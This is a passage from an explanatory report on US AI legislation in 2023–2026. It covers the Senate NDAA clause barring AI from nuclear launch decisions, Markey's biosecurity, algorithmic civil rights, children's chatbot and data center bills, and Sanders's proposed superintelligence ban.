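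On June 2 Gillibrand introduced a bill that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. Liang listed it among several proposals from those weeks, including one from Adam Schiff of California and another from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Of these, Gillibrand's went furthest on nuclear targeting. It could even cover software that proposes targets to an officer, which the 2023 bill would have allowed, depending on how it defines the use of AI.

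### The Armed Services Committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, S. 4784, on June 10. Its provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI include the nuclear rule, a single clause that would keep AI and autonomous systems out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

The other provisions would write rules for lethal autonomous weapons into law, though the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for them and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. People would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase from Directive 3000.09 that the Pentagon had never clearly defined. The committee spelled out some of what that phrase requires: operators must be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails, and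 the system must record how it selected its targets.

The text would also put the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that same month, so the provision would protect the review from the kind of quiet revision that supporters of the 2023 bill worried about. The testing requirements may be harder to meet, because the administration had proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational test office, which is responsible for them, by two-thirds.

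### Comparison with the 2023 bill

Markey's bill restricted spending and applied to every federal agency. The committee's clause prohibits the use of the technology directly, but it is part of a framework for the military, so it may not cover the CIA or other civilian agencies. This difference matters little in practice because the military operates the nuclear arsenal. Both texts are open to the objection that Congress cannot tell a commander in chief how to fight, though the committee's clause may be slightly more vulnerable because it does not rely on Congress's control of spending.

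The committee's clause is better drafted on the central question of launch. The 2023 ban depended on the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, while the newer clause depends on whether AI or autonomy made the decision to launch. An American version of the Soviet Perimeter system would be much harder to justify under that test, even if people had loaded its targets in advance. The clause also covers detonation, which could matter for a weapon already in flight.

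The rule remains somewhat ambiguous. The better reading is that a machine decides to initiate a launch if it concludes that an attack is under way and launches because of that conclusion. But supporters of McGiffin and Lowther's plan for automated retaliation could say that the president made the decision before the crisis and the machine only executed it. Congress could settle the point by requiring a human order after the warning.

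The committee's clause is weaker than the 2023 bill on targeting because the committee included no equivalent of Markey's targeting clause. It also did not adopt Gillibrand's ban. The committee's general requirements for human judgment and targeting records might offer some protection if they apply to nuclear planning systems, but they regulate the military's use of such software rather than prohibit it. Neither the committee's clause nor the 2023 bill restricts AI that only advises the president.

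One of the 2023 bill's main weaknesses was that it gave Congress no way to learn about a forbidden system before someone used it. The committee addressed this with reviews, testing and a record of near misses, which would give the Pentagon, and potentially Congress, more chances to notice a problem early.

### Whether Markey's bill influenced the clause

Most of the committee's language comes from a bill that Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware introduced on June 8, two days before the committee finished its work. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority agreed to include the text in the base bill, along with substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam proposal.

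Liang describes the nuclear clause as a move that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought in 2023. This shows that they proposed the rule earlier, but not that Reed and Coons took it from them. Markey does not sit on the Armed Services Committee, and the clause uses neither his bill's funding mechanism nor its definitions. It most resembles the bill's nonbinding declaration that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

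Even that resemblance is weak evidence, because the idea was common by 2026. A national commission had recommended it in 2021, the Pentagon had adopted a version in 2022, Biden and Xi had endorsed it, and Slotkin had put it in a bill in March. Markey and his cosponsors may have helped make the rule familiar in Congress, but there is no direct evidence that their bill shaped the text.

No Republican senator cosponsored S. 1394 in 2023, but three years later a Republican majority put a similar rule in its own defense bill. Trump may have made this easier. When Time asked him in early April about AI making lethal decisions, he said, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it", and called it a decision for a president. It probably also helped that the clause was part of a package that encouraged the military to use more AI, and that it came from senators with no record of trying to shrink the nuclear arsenal.

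### The defense bill in December 2026

The clause is not yet law, and disputes that have little to do with AI have delayed the bill that contains it. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on July 14 to protest the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported. This also held up the AI provisions that members of their own party had written.

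The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. Chantelle Lee (2026) also reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes for that measure. The Senate text was still the committee-approved version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

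Negotiators made progress in the autumn. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the NDAA had "come together" well enough to pass if it were attached to another bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune wanted to combine it with a stopgap spending bill before government funding ran out on December 11. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the stopgap alone and possibly take up the NDAA a week later. Senators had not released the negotiated text by the morning of December 7, though Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026) quoted a Politico report that they might do so that day.

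Until they do, it is uncertain whether the nuclear clause has survived. Both parties accepted it in committee, which is a good sign. The framework around it may be more vulnerable, since *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. Negotiators could keep the ban and drop some of the testing rules, or reduce the ban to another statement of policy like the one in the fiscal 2025 law.

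If Congress does not pass the NDAA by January 3, 2027, the clause will lapse, as Markey's bill did two years earlier. The clause's supporters would then have to start again in a new Congress, with Democrats in control of the House.

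## Markey's later AI bills, from biosecurity to data centers

On July 18, 2023, less than three months after Markey introduced the nuclear bill, he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills on the risk that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons. These two bills and the nuclear bill are his clearest work on catastrophic risk. His later bills mostly concern everyday uses of AI, such as screening tenants, managing workers and talking to children.

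### AI and biological weapons

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have directed the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, a senior health official, to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, on purpose or by accident. The bill gives open-source models and large language models as examples of what to examine. The second bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, would have required the health secretary to write a plan for dealing with such misuse.

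Neither bill would have placed any duty on AI companies. Both were much smaller steps than the nuclear bill's ban, but they addressed a different kind of problem. The government owns its nuclear weapons and can forbid itself to let autonomous AI launch them. Biological misuse could come from anyone with a capable model and a laboratory, and Congress would first need to know how much the models helped.

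The same week, Markey and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that went further. Their Securing Gene Synthesis Act would have required companies that make DNA to order to screen their products, according to *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks* (2023), from Markey's office. Screening could catch a dangerous order whether or not AI had helped design it.

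Unlike the nuclear bill, the risk assessment bill had outside support. Its endorsers included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, according to *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), from Markey's office. Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, led the House version.

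The bill never left committee, but part of it progressed as part of a larger bill. On July 20, 2023, the Senate health committee voted 17–3 to advance a renewal of the country's main pandemic preparedness law, according to AHA's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2023). The renewal included a request for the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to report on AI's health risks. The legislation then stalled over disagreements in the House. A health package that contained the renewal failed in late 2024, according to Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*.

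Senator Ted Budd and Markey reintroduced the preparedness bill in February 2025, this time with Budd as the lead sponsor. The announcement from Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), cited research in which AI quickly designed highly toxic compounds, and a news report that the Chinese app DeepSeek had given instructions for a bioweapon attack. These examples show that AI can produce dangerous information, but not whether a person could have made a working weapon with it, which is a question the other 2023 bill would have asked the government to investigate. The preparedness bill went to the health committee and will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

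### Discrimination by algorithm

Markey first introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024. He argues for it by citing the case of a Massachusetts woman who applied for an apartment in 2021 and was turned down because an algorithm gave her a low score. She provided references showing 16 years of on-time rent payments but was told that nobody could override the score. She sued, alleging discrimination by race and income, and settled.

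He and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, reintroduced the bill in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists four Democratic senators as cosponsors: Cory Booker, Merkley, Warren and Mazie Hirono. The bill, S. 3308, went to the Commerce Committee, on which Markey sits.

The act would cover algorithms that affect access to jobs, housing, credit, education, health care and other important opportunities. It would bar companies from selling or using them in ways that discriminate, including through an unjustified "disparate impact", where a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others.

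Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights* explains how the checks would work. The company that develops a tenant-scoring program would evaluate the harm it might cause, and the landlord would evaluate the intended use. If either found harm plausible, it would have to hire an independent auditor before going ahead. The landlord would also review the program every year and hire an auditor if the review found harm.

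The weakness is that the companies make the first judgment about harm. A developer that finds no plausible harm avoids the cost of an audit, so it has a reason not to look hard. Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private individuals might discourage this.

Markey describes the bill as giving people a right to appeal an algorithm's decision to a human, but the text would leave the FTC to decide which decisions people could appeal and when a company must offer a human decision-maker from the start. The commission would weigh how serious the decision was, the risk of harm and whether human involvement was practical. The woman in Massachusetts would probably have a good claim to an appeal, but the bill alone would not guarantee her one.

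At the bill's reintroduction, Markey cited findings that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones, partly because of biased algorithms, and that AI models missed liver disease twice as often in women as in men. The Boston broadcaster GBH reported that Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, responded to concerns about slowing innovation by saying that harm and discrimination are not innovation. Her response does not address how much the audits would cost or how many harmful systems they would catch.

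A second bill, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems (BIAS) Act, would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees covered algorithms to have a civil rights office with experts on algorithmic bias. The offices would report to Congress within a year and every two years after that, and the Justice Department would set up a working group for them. The bill relies on those reports to prompt action and would not itself ban biased systems.

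Markey first introduced the BIAS Act in December 2023 and reintroduced it in January 2026 with Representative Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat. It had six other Senate sponsors and eleven in the House, all Democrats, according to *Sen. Markey, Rep. Lee Reintroduce Legislation to Mandate Civil Rights Offices* (2026), from Markey's office. Neither civil rights bill had advanced by mid-July 2026.

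### The fight over state AI laws

While these bills were pending, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 budget package, included the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Markey actively opposed the ban, and his office says that he "assembled a robust coalition" against it. But with a vote that lopsided, nearly every Republican must have opposed it too, so his efforts can explain only part of the result. The victory was also incomplete, because Trump later issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress.

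AI companies and their allies argued that different rules in every state would slow innovation and help China. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to block state laws. Markey also dislikes a patchwork of state laws, but because it "would leave too many people exposed", as he told the Guardian, according to The Next Web's *A US senator has a plan to make AI answer*. He wants federal protections for everyone.

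This only partly answers the companies, which would still face different state rules because Markey wants Congress to regulate AI and leave states free to do so as well. His case against the ten-year ban is stronger, because the ban would have stopped states from acting when Congress itself had passed almost nothing to protect people.

### Chatbots and children

On March 25, 2026, Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would apply when a chatbot company knows, or the circumstances make clear, that a user is under 18. The chatbot would have to tell the child at the start of each session, and at least every 30 minutes, that it is not human. It could not show advertisements or use features designed to keep the child coming back, such as badges, most push alerts and the bubbles that imitate a person typing.

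The bill would also restrict a chatbot's memory. When replying to a child, a chatbot could use only recent information from the current session, within a time limit set by the FTC. Companies could not build a personality profile of the child or train models on the child's data, except to find and fix safety problems. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce these rules, and parents could sue for damages.

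Nineteen organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers and Common Sense Media, had endorsed the bill by July 21, according to *Momentum Builds for Senator Markey’s Legislation to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* (2026), from Senator Edward Markey's office. The bill regulates design and data but does not require proof of safety before release, so Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project overstated it by saying that companies would have to prove they "built it safely first".

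Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, liked that the bill does not force companies to check ages, which can be invasive. But this means a child who seems to be an adult gets no protection. A company might even prefer not to find out a user's age, although the bill's reference to circumstances would make deliberate ignorance harder to defend.

Markey has had more success with a broader children's privacy bill, COPPA 2.0, which he wrote with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. It would extend the protections of a 1998 law, which Markey sponsored in the House, to teenagers under 17 and ban advertising targeted at individual children and teens. The Senate passed it without opposition on March 5, 2026, and the House passed its own version inside a larger bill on June 29, by 267 to 117. By mid-July the two chambers had not agreed on a single text.

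### The AI Accountability Agenda

Markey gathered these bills into the AI Accountability Agenda on July 10, 2026. Its six priorities are workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centers and sharing the wealth that AI creates. The agenda covers 11 bills, which Congress would consider separately. Some are only loosely related to AI. The Equal Tax Act, for example, would tax investment income like wages for people who make over $1 million.

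According to the *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Edward Markey's office, the No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying primarily on automated systems to hire, fire or promote. Employers would have to disclose the systems, evaluate their effects on workers before using them, and let workers appeal to a human. The Right to Override Act would require health care facilities and health plans to let people override AI decisions, and would protect staff who disagree with the software.

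Two of Markey's proposals address data centers. The AI Environmental Impacts Act would require companies to report the energy use and environmental effects of AI data centers in a standard format, and would fine those that failed to comply. The Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act, which Markey released as a discussion draft, would require a company to get a federal certificate before starting construction.

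The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would issue the certificate if it found that a data center "will not harm the public interest", The Next Web reported. The FCC would consider air, water, noise, energy costs, the power grid, wildlife and the local economy. The company would also have to pay for the grid equipment it needed, supply or fund enough clean energy to cover its demand, and meet labor standards.

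The FCC is an odd choice for this job because it regulates communications and has little experience with wells or power plants. The draft would have it consult the Environmental Protection Agency and local zoning boards, which would help but also add steps to an already long process. Companies would still need state and local permits.

The agenda makes a stronger case on electricity than on water. It cites an estimate that data centers added $9.3 billion to customers' costs in 2025 in a grid region covering all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. It also describes a woman in rural Georgia whose well filled with sediment after construction began nearby, but the developer denies responsibility. The reporting bill could help regulators settle disputes like hers.

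Markey wanted the agenda to address "what's happening right now". Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) announced it as protection from the "immediate harms of AI", and Markey complained in the announcement that people had talked for too long about the technology's future. The agenda contains nothing on nuclear weapons, biological threats or humans losing control of AI. He could have drawn on existing proposals, since his preparedness bill with Budd was still pending and a Senate committee had put a rule against AI nuclear launches in the defense bill a month earlier.

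Markey gave a personal reason for the agenda. His father lost a finger to a factory machine before modern safety laws existed, and Markey sees AI as another technology that has developed faster than the rules for it. The Next Web considered the agenda's prospects poor and noted that most of his bills were stuck.

### Human review in the later bills

Several of these bills would let a person overrule a machine. A fired worker could appeal to a human, and a rejected tenant might be able to as well. A nurse could refuse to follow an AI recommendation. These rules apply the basic idea of Markey's nuclear bill, meaningful human control, to much more ordinary decisions, though he does not make the comparison in the agenda.

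An appeal can reverse a firing or a rejected lease, even if the person has lost income or a home in the meantime, but it cannot reverse a nuclear launch. The Right to Override Act is the closest to the nuclear bill because it would let a nurse step in before the patient came to harm.

The agenda also describes a California nurse who knew that an AI system had wrongly flagged a patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She could ask a doctor to approve an override but risked punishment if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood as the system required. The patient did not have sepsis. Markey's health care bill would protect staff in her position, but his nuclear bill did not protect an officer who doubted a computer's warning.

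### The 2026 election and the next Congress

Markey released the agenda during a reelection campaign in which his age was a bigger issue than AI. On September 1 he won the Democratic primary against Representative Seth Moulton, who was 47 and called for generational change. Kruesi reported that perhaps no issue defined the race more than transgender rights (*Massachusetts Sen. Markey wins primary over opponent who called for generational change*, 2026). On November 3 Markey defeated John Deaton, a Republican lawyer and former Marine, according to WAMC's *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid* (2026).

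Markey called the midterms a referendum on AI and data centers in a speech in Washington on December 1. He said that voters wanted protections and would be unsatisfied if Congress had nothing to show them in two years. He compared AI with broadband, which he had helped to regulate through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and asked whether AI would benefit everyone or "just the companies that stand to profit". Saxena (2026) reported the speech for Broadband Breakfast, which hosted the event.

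In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their House vote, but the subject came last of five, far behind corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%. "Referendum" is therefore too strong for the country as a whole. Markey has stronger evidence on data centers. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reported that at least 14 Ohio municipalities had passed bans or restrictions, and that Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona had elected candidates who promised to limit construction or put conditions on it.

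Democrats will control Congress from January, and the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that they are eager to act on AI. Markey will have more allies chairing committees, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

### Sanders's superintelligence bill

Some of Markey's allies want to go much further than he has proposed. On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

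Sanders, who had cosponsored Markey's 2023 nuclear bill, said the United States would need to cooperate with China and compared the task to Cold War arms control. He said Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A pause on AI development combined with international agreements is closer to the nuclear freeze than anything in Markey's agenda.

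Markey does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, names only Sanders and Casar as sponsors, but that does not mean Markey opposes it.
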